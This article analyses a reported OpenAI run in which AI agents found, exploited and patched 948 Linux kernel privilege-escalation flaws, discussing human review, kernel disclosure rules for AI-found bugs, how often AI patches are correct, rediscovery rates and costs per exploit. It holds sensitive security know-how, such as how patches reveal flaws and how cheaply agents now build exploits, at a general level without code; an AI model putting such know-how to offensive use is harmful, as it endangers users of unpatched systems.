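Antipov reports that human specialists checked the cause of each error, how the exploit worked and the proposed patch before sending the material to the kernel's developers. Checking the cause and the exploit together can help reviewers notice when a patch fixes a different flaw from the one the exploit uses. In an early run, some exploits gained root access through a flaw other than the one under test.

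Reports disagree about how much of this review was finished by November. OpenNET writes that a human checked every exploit and every patch, while *ИИ-агенты OpenAI обнаружили 948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux* describes the remaining patches as still under review, with OpenAI planning to send them gradually. The second account is more plausible, because at four hours per flaw, OpenAI would have needed about 47 full-time reviewers to review all 948 in ten working days. OpenNET's sentence probably describes the rule that nothing is sent out without a human check.

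OpenAI gave a fuller account of this kind of review in June, when it described what Trail of Bits engineers did for Patch the Planet:

- They reproduced the evidence for each finding and removed duplicates.
- They compared the finding with the project's own documentation and threat model, which is its statement of the attacks it tries to prevent.
- They reassessed how severe the flaw was and decided which ones to repair first.
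- They wrote and submitted patches in the form each project's maintainers prefer.

Reviewers can reject a technically correct finding because it falls outside the threat model. For example, an attacker usually gains little from an error that only root can trigger. OpenAI's exploits started from an ordinary account, so most of the 948 flaws should pass this check easily. Reviewers would spend more time assessing severity and checking for duplicates.

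### "Found and patched"

By November, OpenAI had sent kernel maintainers hundreds of reports and patches, beginning with the most serious flaws. The agents wrote 948 proposed patches, but many had not yet reached anyone who could accept them. The headline of Fadilpašić's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel security issues* (2026) and Leong's phrase "found and fixed" both suggest that more of the flaws had been fixed.

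| Status when the study ended | Flaws | Share of 948 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fixed in the main source code | 61 | 6% |
| Fix in preparation | 43 | 5% |
| Under public discussion | 299 | 32% |

The counts come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI обнаружили 948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux*, and Antipov gives the same ones. They include work by other researchers and developers, so we can't tell from them how many of OpenAI's own patches maintainers accepted. The groups may overlap, so they cover at most 403 flaws, which leaves at least 545 with no fix, no fix in preparation and no public discussion.

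OpenAI's title, *A thousand fewer paths to root*, is best read as a forecast, because 887 of the 948 paths were still open in the kernel's main source code at the end of the study.

### From a report to an updated machine

Nobody can accept 948 kernel patches at once, because different maintainers look after different parts of the code. Someone who finds a security flaw reports it to the maintainers of the affected part. If the flaw should stay secret for now, they also write to the kernel's security list, a private mailing list whose small team helps find the right maintainer. The maintainer checks the report, often asks for changes to the patch or rewrites it, and passes the result upwards, eventually to Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still decides what goes into its main version, the mainline.

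The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* requires reporters to give the range of kernel versions that a flaw affects, and the kernel security team does not process a report without it. The rule exists because a significant share of reports concern bugs that developers have already fixed. OpenAI was at particular risk of sending such reports because its agents studied one version of the code while maintainers went on changing it. Somebody therefore had to check each finding against the newest version shortly before sending it.

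Every patch also needs a line in which a named person certifies that they have the right to contribute the code. A model can't certify this, so a person must take responsibility for the patch, however much of it an agent wrote.

A patch accepted into the mainline is only about halfway to most machines, because few run the mainline version. The maintainers of the stable releases, led by Greg Kroah-Hartman, copy important fixes into older supported versions, which can take extra work if the surrounding code has changed. Distributions such as Ubuntu and Red Hat then build and test their own packages. Finally, the machine's owner has to install the update and usually restart the machine, which the operator of a busy server may put off for weeks.

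The kernel project generally assigns a CVE number once a fix is available, so most of the 948 flaws would not have had one in early November. Its developers think almost any kernel bug might be a security problem, and they would rather number a harmless bug than miss a dangerous one. The number of kernel CVEs is therefore a poor measure of the risk to users.

#### Embargoes

Developers of other software often agree on an embargo, during which everyone who knows about a flaw keeps it secret until the fix is ready, so that the flaw and the updated packages can be published on the same day. The kernel's security team accepts embargoes but keeps them short, usually only days. The team concentrates on getting the fix into the kernel and leaves it to the reporter to warn the distributions.

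People who report kernel flaws don't always notify the distributions. The security firm Theori apparently reported Copy Fail to the kernel's developers but not to the major distributions, which then had no head start in preparing their updates.

### The 2026 rules for flaws found with AI

In May 2026, five months before OpenAI's October run, Torvalds complained on the kernel's mailing list that AI reports had made the security list "almost entirely unmanageable". Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* quotes him as saying the worst of it was "enormous duplication", because different people were finding the same things with the same tools. Members of the list spent their time forwarding messages to the right maintainer or replying that somebody had fixed the bug a week or a month earlier.

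Torvalds was drawing attention to new rules by Willy Tarreau, a longtime kernel developer. Tarreau writes in *PATCH v2 3/3 Documentation* that AI-assisted reports typically meet the project's standards when the reporter has verified both the issue and the proposed fix. The rules set requirements for the length and format of such reports and for how reporters assess a flaw's impact. Kroah-Hartman endorsed the rules, which are meant to reduce the work each report causes.

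Under the kernel's rules, reporters should treat flaws they found with AI as public. Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use* quotes the reason, which is that such bugs "systematically surface simultaneously across multiple researchers, often on the same day." An embargo helps only while attackers don't know about the flaw. If several researchers find it on the same day with the same tool, an attacker with that tool may have found it too. Secrecy then achieves little, and it leads to more duplicate reports because researchers can't see that someone has already reported the flaw.

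The one exception to this openness is the program that triggers the flaw. Reporters should not post it, but should mention that they have it and give it to the maintainer privately on request. A finished test program can save an attacker most of the work that a written description would leave.

How well the reasoning fits the flaws OpenAI found is debatable. Nobody outside the company could use GPT-6 Cyber in October, so other researchers were less likely to arrive at the same list on the same day. But GPT-5.6 Sol had already exploited 166 kernel flaws in July, and other companies' models were also finding them. The rule probably suits the easier of the 948 flaws very well. The hardest ones might have stayed secret longer, but only until the next generation of models reached the public.

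### How often are AI-written patches correct?

The best-known test of AI-written security patches came from 1Password, which makes a password manager. Its research unit published the results on 6 August 2026 under the name FLAWED ("Fix-Like Artifacts with Embedded Defects"). The researchers asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six complex, recently disclosed flaws. eSecurityPlanet's *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time* lists the affected software as Linux, Google Chrome, Apache ActiveMQ, Spring AI, Exim and Gemini CLI. The models wrote 6,480 patches, of which 6,080 were valid enough to grade.

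In the main scenario, the models received a mix of correct and incorrect information about the flaw. According to 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), only 26% of the patches removed the flaw without doing other damage. TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short* gives the figures for the rest.

| Outcome | Share of patches |
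|---|---:|
| Removed the flaw without other damage | 26.0% |
| Removed the flaw but changed how the program behaves | 20.1% |
| Left at least one known way to exploit the flaw | 49.3% |
| Introduced a new security problem | 2.3% |
| Left the flaw exploitable and added new ways to attack | 2.2% |

The last three rows add up to the 53.9% that 1Password counts as defective, apart from rounding. More than a third of the patches that removed the flaw were fragile, meaning they did not fully fix the underlying problem. Excluding them lowers the success rate from 26% to about 17%.

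Carefully vetted guidance on what was wrong and how to repair it raised the models' success rate only from 26% to 31%, and wrong information lowered it to 15%. A person who gives a model correct guidance therefore still has to check its output.

flyingpenguin's hostile blog post *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* criticizes the study, citing a passage in which the researchers admit that their grading system missed most of the defects it was supposed to catch. This serious weakness makes the exact percentages doubtful, but it doesn't support using AI patches without review. If the graders overlooked defects, some of the patches in the 26% were also bad, and the true success rate was lower.

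Kroah-Hartman got a better result from an informal trial, which he described in March 2026. He gave an AI tool what he called a "really stupid prompt", and it returned 60 problems in the kernel with a fix for each. About two thirds of the patches were correct. The others were wrong but still pointed to a more or less real problem. Even the correct patches needed tidying up and better descriptions before he could use them.

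The two results differ so much partly because 1Password chose complex flaws, which often need changes in several places, while a quick search of the kernel mostly turns up simple mistakes that are easy to fix. Kroah-Hartman also judged the patches by eye, as a maintainer would, and may have missed defects that a systematic test would find, but his knowledge of the kernel far exceeds what is built into any grading system.

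#### What this means for the 948 patches

Neither rate applies directly to OpenAI's patches. 1Password tested older, general-purpose models, and only one of the six flaws it used was in Linux. Its results also varied widely between codebases. GPT-6 Cyber is a newer model with extra security training, and OpenAI's agents had exploits to test their patches with. These advantages should raise the success rate, but no one has published a figure for the increase.

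The rates still give a rough range. At 1Password's 26%, about 250 of the 948 patches would be sound and 700 would not. At Kroah-Hartman's two thirds, about 630 would be sound and more than 300 would not. Even if OpenAI did considerably better than two thirds, its reviewers could still have a hundred or more bad patches to catch.

Instead of just rejecting a faulty patch, those reviewers can explain what is wrong and have the agent try again until the patch passes review. Feedback on a specific failure should be more effective than general guidance at the start, because the agent learns which route it left open or which program it broke. This process could probably produce correct patches for most of the 948 flaws, but it requires human attention. According to SecurityBrief UK, the 1Password report also describes checking patches as a bottleneck.

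Even incorrect first drafts also have some value. A maintainer who receives a poor patch along with a clear account of the flaw and a program that triggers it can discard the patch and write a better one. An incorrect patch is dangerous when it looks right to a tired reviewer, because the report gets closed and everyone stops looking at a flaw that attackers can still use.

### More work for maintainers

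Kernel maintainers used to complain that AI reports were mostly rubbish, but that changed at the start of 2026. In *AI bug reports went from junk to legit overnight* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026), Kroah-Hartman said that the reports had become useful and that he couldn't explain the sudden change. Torvalds's complaint two months later is consistent with this, because correct reports take more work than nonsensical ones, which a maintainer can delete. A correct report needs a fix, a review and a place in the next release, and if five people send the same one, somebody has to answer all five.

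The effect is visible in the number of CVEs fixed in each kernel release. *Число исправляемых CVE в ядре Linux приблизилось к 2000 на релиз* (2026), a Russian news report, describes a chart that Kroah-Hartman published on 28 August. Linux versions 6.9 to 6.19 fixed an average of about 500 problems with CVE numbers per release. From version 7.0 the figure was above 1,000, and in version 7.2 it was above 1,500. Kroah-Hartman joked that some random tools seemed to have become slightly better at finding bugs in recent months.

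The chart counts repairs, mostly of bugs that were already in the kernel, so it doesn't mean that the kernel has become three times as dangerous. TechSpot adds that the great majority of kernel CVE numbers concern minor problems, obsolete drivers (the code for particular devices) or features that hardly anyone uses. Maintainers have responded in part by deleting old code, which then needs no more patches. In 2026 they removed a batch of old drivers and the whole subsystem for ISDN, a digital telephone standard from the 1980s.

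OpenAI's list is large even by this standard. A new kernel version comes out every nine or ten weeks, and 948 extra repairs would equal about 60% of the CVE repairs in version 7.2. They would also be unusually demanding, because each flaw gives root access and few can wait. The work would be spread unevenly, since some parts of the kernel have several active maintainers and others have one person who also has another job.

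This explains why OpenAI sends its reports in batches, but the delay can harm users. Maintainers can't repair a flaw that OpenAI hasn't reported, and an attacker could find it independently in the meantime. Sending the most serious flaws first reduces this risk if OpenAI can tell which ones they are. Sending everything at once would let the maintainers, who know the code best, decide which flaws are most urgent, but it could also bury the urgent reports under the others.

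As a compromise, OpenAI could give maintainers a short private list of all the affected places, then send full reports in order of severity. Maintainers could then see which parts of the kernel had the most flaws and perhaps delete or rewrite some of them instead of repairing 30 flaws one by one. They could also stop spending time on problems that OpenAI had already analysed.

AI can also take over some of the extra work. Automated reviewers already examine patches sent to the kernel's mailing lists, and they often point out obvious mistakes before a maintainer opens the message. Kroah-Hartman finds this helpful because the submitter can prepare a better version by the next day. These automated reviews don't replace the maintainer's judgement, and Kroah-Hartman has said the growing number of AI reports and patches still means more for people to review.

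### The patch as a clue for attackers

A fix becomes public as soon as it enters the kernel's main source code, and anyone can compare the old code with the new. If the change adds a missing length check, a skilled reader can work out the flaw, which is still present on every machine running the older version. Kernel developers can't hide the code, but they sometimes describe security fixes in neutral terms to make the flaws less obvious.

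For a long time, defenders could count on some delay at this point because experts needed days or weeks to turn a patch into an exploit. AI agents have shortened that time. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that agents can now build working exploits from publicly available clues about a flaw. He argues that this weakens traditional embargoes and that open-source projects have to produce and release fixes faster.

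OpenAI's kernel run supports his concern. The agents wrote exploits for more than half of the flaws they had reproduced, and they had to find those flaws without a patch. Starting from a patch should be easier, because the patch shows roughly what the mistake is and where, so an attacker would not need a model as strong as GPT-6 Cyber.

Maintainers had fixed 61 of the flaws by the end of the study. Once a flaw is fixed, attackers can learn about it from the source code instead of having to discover it themselves. Servers that don't yet have the fix are therefore less safe than before, which leaves the owners of machines that are updated slowly in the worst position.

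Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, announced in September 2026 that it was moving to a two-week cycle for its stable release updates because AI was finding so many bugs (Slashdot, *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs*, 2026). A fix that just misses one update can wait almost two weeks for the next, and then the owner still has to install it. That is quick by the standards of a few years ago, but an agent that can turn a patch into an exploit within a day would still have most of those two weeks to use it.

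## How many of the flaws were already known

Shao reported that 588 of the 948 flaws were previously unknown, which would leave 360 (38%) that were already known. When the ten-day study ended, developers had fixed 61 of the flaws in the kernel's main source code and people were publicly discussing another 299, which adds up to exactly 360. "Previously unknown" therefore most likely means that a flaw was neither fixed in the main source code nor under public discussion when the study ended.

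### Reconciling the figures

This definition is an inference from the arithmetic. The match could be a coincidence, but it probably isn't. Subtracting one or more of the three published counts (61, 43 and 299) from 948 gives six results between 400 and 900, so an unrelated figure in that range would match one of them only about 1% of the time. The same counts also explain the other figures in circulation.

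| Figure | Likely origin | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| 588 previously unknown | 948 − 61 − 299 | Exact |
| A third under public discussion | 299 of 948 | 31.5%, rounded up |
| More than 100 patched or being patched | 61 + 43 | 104 |
| About 300 more under public discussion | 299 | Rounded up |

The "third" appears in the line under Fadilpašić's headline. A third of 948 is 316, so the difference of 17 is ordinary rounding.

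If "about 300 more" means that the groups don't overlap, they cover 403 flaws and leave 545, which is 43 short of 588. Rounding doesn't explain this gap, which equals the number of flaws that had a fix in preparation. Those 43 may belong to the 299, since kernel developers usually post patches to public mailing lists before anyone accepts them. Or OpenAI may have counted them as previously unknown because its own reports had prompted the fixes. Both explanations fit the numbers, and neither Antipov nor *ИИ-агенты OpenAI обнаружили 948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux* settles which is right.

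### Unknown to whom, and on what date

By this definition, the 588 flaws were unknown to the public, but some people may still have known about them. A flaw that someone had reported privately to the kernel's security team would count as unknown, and so would one that an intelligence service had been using for years. OpenAI may also have known about some of them, because GPT-5.6 Sol had exploited 166 kernel flaws in July and the October agents probably found some of those again.

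The study counted flaws as known if they were public by the time it ended, although "previously" suggests a cutoff before the agents searched the code. If another researcher posted a flaw on the eighth day, it would count as known even though it was not public when the search began. At least 588 flaws, and probably more, were therefore missing from the public record at the start.

None of these figures include flaws that developers had fixed before the run, because the agents studied current code. Most of the 61 fixes presumably reached the main source code after OpenAI copied it.

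Somebody also had to decide whether a public message was about the same flaw as one on OpenAI's list, which can be difficult. Google's automated tester syzbot, for example, posts kernel crashes to public mailing lists, and some of them stay open for months. A crash report may describe a flaw without anyone realising that it can give root access. If OpenAI counted such reports, then some of the 299 flaws were publicly known as bugs but not as ways to gain root access.

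### Did other people find the 360?

The counts of known flaws include those found by other researchers and developers, but may also include some that OpenAI itself reported. The company sent maintainers hundreds of reports, and the kernel's rules treat flaws found with AI as public, so some of the 299 discussions may have begun with a message from OpenAI. If so, other people had found fewer than 360 of the flaws, and more than 588 were new.

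Most of the 299 discussions probably started with somebody other than OpenAI. The definition is some evidence of this, since it would be strange for OpenAI to subtract flaws from its count of new discoveries because it had announced them itself.

The 61 fixes are harder to attribute. Linux Pro Magazine's *2,000 Vulnerabilities per Linux Release* puts the number of flaws with CVE numbers in version 7.2 at nearly 2,000, based on Kroah-Hartman's chart, while the Russian report on the same chart put it above 1,500. With a release every nine or ten weeks, that is about 210 to 320 repairs in ten days. The 61 would be a fifth to almost a third of them, a large share for flaws that give root access, since most kernel CVE numbers concern minor problems. Either outside researchers were already concentrating on the most dangerous flaws, or OpenAI's reports prompted some of the repairs.

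OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the date and author of the first public message about each of the 299 flaws. This would help attackers little because the messages are already public.

### How often people found the same flaw before AI agents

Security researchers call it rediscovery when someone independently finds a flaw that another person already knows about. Two studies from 2017 produced quite different estimates of how often this happens.

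For *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the research institute RAND obtained a private collection of about 200 exploits for flaws that had been secret, and checked which of the flaws had since become public and when. On average, a flaw stayed secret for 6.9 years. Each year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in such a collection.

*Taking Stock* (2017), by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, used public records of more than 4,300 flaws in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the Android system and the encryption library OpenSSL to look for flaws that more than one person had reported. It estimated that 15% to 20% of flaws are rediscovered within a year. For Android, the rate was 13.9% within 60 days.

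The studies' results differ partly because they sampled different flaws. Someone who collects exploits for private use has reason to choose flaws that others are unlikely to find, while Chrome and Android attract many researchers who are paid for reports. Both methods also miss some rediscoveries. RAND's method can't detect a second group that found a flaw and kept it secret, and public records don't always include duplicate reports.

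These rates give a rough idea of how many of the 948 flaws other people would have found during a ten-day study in 2017, assuming the chance of rediscovery is the same every day.

| Basis | Published rate | Expected among 948 flaws in ten days |
|---|---|---:|
| RAND, private exploits | 5.7% in a year | 1 to 2 |
| Herr and colleagues, all software | 15% to 20% in a year | 4 to 6 |
| Herr and colleagues, Android | 13.9% in 60 days | About 23 |

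OpenAI's 360 is more than 15 times the highest of these estimates, but the comparison isn't fair, because some of the public discussions may have started months before the study and OpenAI may have started others. Even if nine out of ten of the 360 are excluded for these reasons, the remaining 36 are still more than expected from the 2017 rates. Rediscovery therefore seems to have become faster, but it's impossible to tell from these figures by how much.

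### Evidence from 2026

The kernel's rules are based on the assumption that several researchers often find the same flaw on the same day, and Torvalds complained in May about duplicate reports. Both suggest that rediscovery is frequent, but neither gives a rate. Individual cases show how several people can learn of a flaw at once, although not all of these cases are true rediscoveries.

One disputed case is Dirty Frag, a kernel flaw from spring 2026. Hyunwoo Kim reported it to the kernel's security team under an embargo until 12 May. On 7 May "an unrelated third-party" broke the embargo, and Kim published the flaw before all the patches were ready. iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure* treats this as two people finding the same flaw independently. According to Techzine, the third party instead worked out the flaw from a fix that developers had quietly added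 to the public source code.

If Techzine's explanation is right, someone quickly worked out Dirty Frag from a patch, so the case is little evidence of how often people find the same flaw independently. Either way, the flaw became public five days earlier than planned, before users could install a complete fix.

A clue much smaller than a patch may be enough to work out an exploit. Madhavapeddy (2026), in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, describes fixing a flaw in cohttp, a web library for the programming language OCaml. Minutes after he made the proposed fix public, he saw requests in his web server's logs that matched the exact pattern of the flaw. He then found that his own AI agents could work out the exploit from only a rough idea of what the flaw was about.

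The experiment was informal, and Madhavapeddy already knew the answer, so he could recognise a correct result immediately. An attacker with the same hint would have to test each suggestion. The requests in his logs may also have come from an automated scanner that happened to be trying similar patterns. But the experiment shows why the number of people who know about an embargoed flaw matters so much. Any of them could accidentally reveal which program is affected and what kind of mistake it contains, without revealing any code.

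TechSpot reports that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, recently helped find more than 1,000 critical flaws in major open-source projects, including Linux. Nobody has published a comparison between those flaws and OpenAI's 948, so the size of the overlap is unknown. OpenAI's restrictions on GPT-6 Cyber don't apply to Z.ai's model.

### What rediscovery means for secrecy

Keeping flaws secret protects users less when other people often find the same flaws, and the kernel's rule on flaws found with AI reflects this. Secrecy also leaves users unaware that they should switch off the affected feature or watch for attacks.

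The length of OpenAI's list makes secrecy even less reliable, because an attacker needs only one flaw that works on the target machine. Suppose attackers have only a 0.5% chance per month of finding any given one of the 588 flaws. That risk could be reasonable to accept for a single flaw, but across all 588, attackers would find about three in the first month on average. If each discovery is independent, the chance of finding at least one is about 95%. Discoveries made with the same tool tend to cluster, which lowers that chance somewhat but doesn't change the average.

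The exploits are almost the only thing left to keep secret about the 299 flaws under public discussion. OpenAI can still withhold them, which forces attackers to do some of the work themselves. But the flaws need to be fixed quickly, and the fixes need to be installed quickly on machines that run the affected code.

A section of OpenAI's research post is titled "Maintainers are moving quickly to patch vulnerabilities". They fixed 61 flaws in ten days, which is quick for a project that relies on careful human review. At that pace, fixing the remaining 887 would take almost five months, and distributions and machine owners would then need more time to install the fixes. Secrecy would protect the last flaws in the queue only if it lasted that long.

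It may still work for flaws that only the strongest model can find, but those are hard to identify. OpenAI could give older or publicly available models the same areas of code and see which flaws they find. It should report those flaws to maintainers first, because attackers can use the same models.

### Overlap as good news

The overlap is also reassuring, because when a maintainer fixes a flaw or an outside researcher describes the same one, somebody other than OpenAI has concluded that the code is wrong. This confirmation is useful because OpenAI's agents wrote the tests as well as the reports, and at least one of their crashes came from the test equipment. But an outside report confirms only the mistake in the code, unless its author also shows that the flaw gives root access.

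The 360 known flaws are also a sign that defenders were already making progress without GPT-6 Cyber. Many of them use AI too, and the rise in CVE repairs began well before October. If defenders would soon have fixed those flaws anyway, OpenAI's main contribution is the other 588 flaws and the exploits that show which of the known ones are most dangerous.

Capture-recapture, a method used to estimate fish populations, gives a rough estimate of the share already found. If other people had publicly identified 38% of the flaws on OpenAI's list, they had identified about 38% of all such flaws in the kernel. The true share is probably lower, because different searches tend to find the same easy flaws and some of the 360 overlapping flaws may have become public through OpenAI. So most of the kernel flaws that give root access were probably not yet public in October.

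The reverse comparison would show how complete OpenAI's search was. OpenAI could collect the root-access flaws that other people reported in the same version of the kernel and check how many its agents had also found. If the agents had found 90% of them, few flaws would remain for the next search, but if they had found 30%, they would have missed more flaws than the 948 they found.

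## What the $1.2 million covers

The October run used $1,213,430 in API credits, according to Antipov. Developers buy these credits to use OpenAI's models, so the total is what a customer would pay for the same use. Radar Digital reports that it covers finding, validating and exploiting the flaws, as well as generating fixes. Since the total is for the whole run, it should also include unsuccessful work, such as the attempts on the 584 candidates the agents failed to reproduce.

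OpenAI's own cost was probably different. The company runs its models on computers it owns or rents, so if the list price includes a profit, the run cost OpenAI less than $1.2 million. But OpenAI also gave up the income it could have earned by using those computers to serve paying customers. Nobody else could have bought the run at this price in October, because the model was not yet on sale.

### What the total leaves out

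A bill for model use excludes everything that isn't model use. The published accounts confirm some of these other costs more directly than others.

| Cost outside the total | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Earlier runs | Confirmed: the July run has its own price, $513,690 |
| Researchers' review | Confirmed that people did the work; no published cost |
| Test machines | Confirmed that the agents used them; API credits wouldn't normally pay for them |
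| Maintainers' time | Confirmed that maintainers were fixing flaws; no published cost |
| Building the pipeline | Inferred: somebody had to design and debug it |

Adding the July run brings the cost of model use to $1,727,120, or about $1,820 for each of the 948 flaws. That is a fair figure for the cost of the research programme, but it is too high for a repeat of the October run, since OpenAI wouldn't have to pay for the July run again.

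Human review could be one of the larger costs missing from the $1.2 million. If a specialist needs four hours to check a flaw, its exploit and its patch, at an assumed $100 an hour, review adds $400 per flaw and about $380,000 in total. The four hours is also an assumption, but on these figures review would add almost a third to the bill, not counting maintainers' time. One reader of *ИИ-агенты OpenAI обнаружили 948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux* complained in the comments that perhaps nobody had needed these flaws, and now somebody would have to fix them. It is hard to defend the claim that nobody needed them when each flaw gives root access, but the reader is right that somebody has to fix them, and most of the people who do that work aren't employed by OpenAI.

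### Where the money went

Spider's Web reports that the scouts, which chose the code worth reading, cost $3,426. That is 0.3% of the total, or about 68 cents for each of the 5,034 areas they picked. Even if better scouting cost ten times as much, it would add less than 3% to the bill, so OpenAI could afford to have several scouts judge the same code and compare their choices.

*ИИ-агенты OpenAI обнаружили 948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux* also gives an average of $359 for developing a successful exploit, which covers only the step from a reproduced flaw to a working attack. OpenAI's published average of $1,279 covers the whole process from search to patch, although OpenNET describes it as the cost of each exploit.

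At an average of $359 each, the 1,169 working exploits cost about $420,000, or 35% of the total. If the $359 is instead an average over the 948 distinct flaws, the share is 28%. It's unclear whether the $359 includes failed attempts. If it doesn't, the true share could be considerably higher. The remaining money, at most about $870,000, paid for searching for flaws, reproducing them, patching them and any failed attempts not included in the average.

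### One total, many prices

The best-known figure from the run is the cost per flaw. Dividing $1,213,430 by 948 gives $1,279.99, which OpenAI evidently cut to $1,279 and Kovacs rounded to $1,280. The choice of divisor affects the result much more than the rounding does.

| Unit | Count | Cost per unit |
|---|---:|---:|
| Candidate | 2,308 | $526 |
| Reproduced flaw | 1,724 | $704 |
| Working root exploit, including duplicates | 1,169 | $1,038 |
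| Distinct flaw that gives root access | 948 | $1,280 |
| Distinct flaw that was previously unknown | 588 | $2,064 |
| Flaw reported to maintainers | About 300 (assumed) | About $4,000 |

The last row is an estimate because journalists reported only that there were hundreds of flaw reports and patches. If 300 flaws were reported, the same total cost comes to more than seven times as much per reported flaw as per candidate.

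A company estimating the cost of auditing its own software should probably use the $2,064 figure, because it gains little by paying to rediscover flaws that are already published. The $1,280 figure is more useful for studying what the models can do, since an exploit for a known flaw is just as hard to write if the agent doesn't know about the earlier discovery. The cost per candidate is the least useful, because it would fall if a careless analyst agent reported twice as many false alarms.

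All of these figures assign the full cost to one kind of result. The run also produced 291 exploits that leak protected memory, and if each counts as much as a root flaw, the average cost per result falls to $979.

The cost per repaired flaw, which matters most to people who use Linux, is still much higher. Maintainers had fixed 61 of the flaws when the study ended, so the cost was about $19,900 per fix even if OpenAI gets credit for all of them. This figure will fall as maintainers accept more patches.

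### The comparison with competition prizes

OpenAI compared its costs with the prizes at Pwn2Own and TyphoonPWN, two competitions that pay security researchers for new exploits. OpenNET reports prizes of $20,000 to $70,000 for a similar exploit, or 16 to 55 times what OpenAI spent on each flaw. Prizes for all 948 flaws would total $18.9 million to $66.3 million. Antipov notes that this total is hypothetical and that nobody sold the exploits or paid the rewards.

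*TrendAI Zero Day Initiative awards over $1,2m at Pwn2Own* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the Pwn2Own event in Ireland in October paid $1,262,000 for 98 previously unknown flaws, an average of about $12,900 each. OpenAI's lower estimate is 15 times that total, which is more than any competition could pay. The targets in Ireland were mostly devices such as phones, printers and smart home products. Exploits for one phone, Google's Pixel 10, earned $560,000 of the total, according to *Google Pixel 10 Exploits Earned Hackers $560,000 at Pwn2Own* (Kovacs, 2026).

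A prize is high partly because good exploits are scarce. A buyer who has no working root exploit for a system will pay a lot for the first one. A second is useful as a spare in case someone fixes the first flaw, but the buyer has little reason to pay for a hundredth. If someone offered 948 for sale, the price would collapse long before the last one.

Prizes also reward things that OpenAI's test may not have required. Contestants have to demonstrate an exploit on the organiser's machine with limited time and few attempts, so it must work reliably. They risk spending months on a target and finding nothing, or having the maker fix the flaw the week before the contest. The flaw also has to be new, and leaving out the 360 that were already known reduces OpenAI's range to between $11.8 million and $41.2 million, without accounting for the falling value of each extra exploit.

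The comparison is still useful for the first few dozen exploits. At $20,000 each, 61 prizes would cover the whole API bill, and at $70,000 each, 18 would. The agents would therefore have cost less than the prize money even if nine tenths of their exploits were worthless to a buyer. At $100 an hour, a $20,000 prize would pay for 200 hours, or five weeks of one specialist's time, while the agents' average of $1,280 per exploit would pay for less than two days.

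This supports a more modest claim than the $66.3 million does, namely that model use now costs much less than competitions have paid for comparable exploits. The gap would shrink if OpenAI included the cost of reviewers, test machines and the pipeline.

### Published costs of similar work

Anthropic's search of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, offers a cost comparison. Anthropic found a 27-year-old flaw in it. A thousand runs with Mythos Preview cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings. If "several dozen" means 40, the average cost per finding was under $500.

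That is close to OpenAI's $526 per candidate and well below its $1,280 per root exploit. The lower price doesn't show that Anthropic's model was more economical. The most serious OpenBSD flaw let an attacker crash a machine, so it wouldn't have counted among OpenAI's 948 privilege-escalation flaws. The $20,000 also paid for a search that didn't have to turn every finding into a root exploit and a patch.

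After news of OpenAI's run, a reader on a Russian Linux forum asked when OpenBSD would be analyzed the same way. Another replied that OpenBSD's fans didn't have the money to spare. Anthropic's bill suggests that money is no longer much of an obstacle to a search, though a project with few developers may struggle to deal with the results.

The security company Xint ran a narrower test, described in *The falling cost of a hack*. Seven publicly available models looked for one critical flaw in Chrome's V8 engine. The flaw was not in their training data.

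| Work | Model cost | Result |
|---|---:|---|
| OpenAI, Linux, October | $1,213,430 | 948 root flaws, with exploits and patches |
| OpenAI, Linux, July | $513,690 | 166 root flaws, with exploits |
| Anthropic, OpenBSD | Under $20,000 | Several dozen findings |
| Xint, V8, September | $4.24 | One flaw that the testers already knew about |

Xint's $4.24 is far lower than the other figures, but Xint chose a target that it knew contained a critical flaw. The cost of a real search also includes checking code where there is nothing to find. Pricing a discovery by the one run that succeeded has the same problem. Anthropic's runs averaged under $20 each, and a successful run might have cost no more than that, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

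Xint's figures are more useful for following the price over time. The models could not find the flaw in May 2026, but finding it cost $43 in July and about $4 in September. A 25-hour, $350 run with an earlier model had failed to find it. The figures cover only one flaw, and Xint sells automated security testing, so it benefits if customers find them alarming. OpenAI's cost per root flaw fell more slowly over roughly the same months, from about $3,090 in its first kernel run to $1,280 in its second.

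### Exploit cost as a measure of security

OpenAI's post includes a section called "What defenders can learn from exploit costs". Almost no defence is perfect, so engineers can judge one by how much more an attacker has to spend to get past it. A count of flaws doesn't measure this cost. Two systems may have the same number of flaws, but if exploits cost $300 for the first and $30,000 for the second, the second is much safer against an attacker with a small budget.

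In the kernelCTF results, 21 of OpenAI's root exploits also worked in Google's hardened environment. Dividing the full bill by 21 gives roughly $57,800 per exploit, 45 times the figure for the standard distribution, so by this measure hardening is very effective.

The true factor is probably smaller than 45, because the agents hadn't aimed at the hardened environment from the start. A better test would give the agents the same budget for each environment and let them prepare for each one. Engineers could then switch protections on one at a time and see which raises the price most. Maintainers could use the same method to compare parts of the kernel and decide which need a rewrite.

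Prices measured this way go out of date fast. The cost of finding Xint's flaw fell to about a tenth in two months, though nobody had weakened Chrome. A claim that breaking into a system costs $50,000 therefore needs a date and the name of the model used. Comparisons between two systems tested with the same model in the same week should stay accurate longer, although a new model may be unusually good at defeating one particular protection.

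### What attackers save

Attackers need much less than OpenAI paid for. They can stop after the first flaw that works, and they don't need a patch, a report or a maintainer's approval. OpenAI spent an average of about $1,300 per root flaw. Access limits on GPT-6 Cyber keep most attackers from finding one at that price, but cheaper models are improving too.

An attacker who starts with a published flaw can also skip the search, so the $359 average for exploit development is more relevant. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) cites the view of Amazon's security chief, CJ Moses, that AI has lowered the cost of building an attack from a patch or a public warning.

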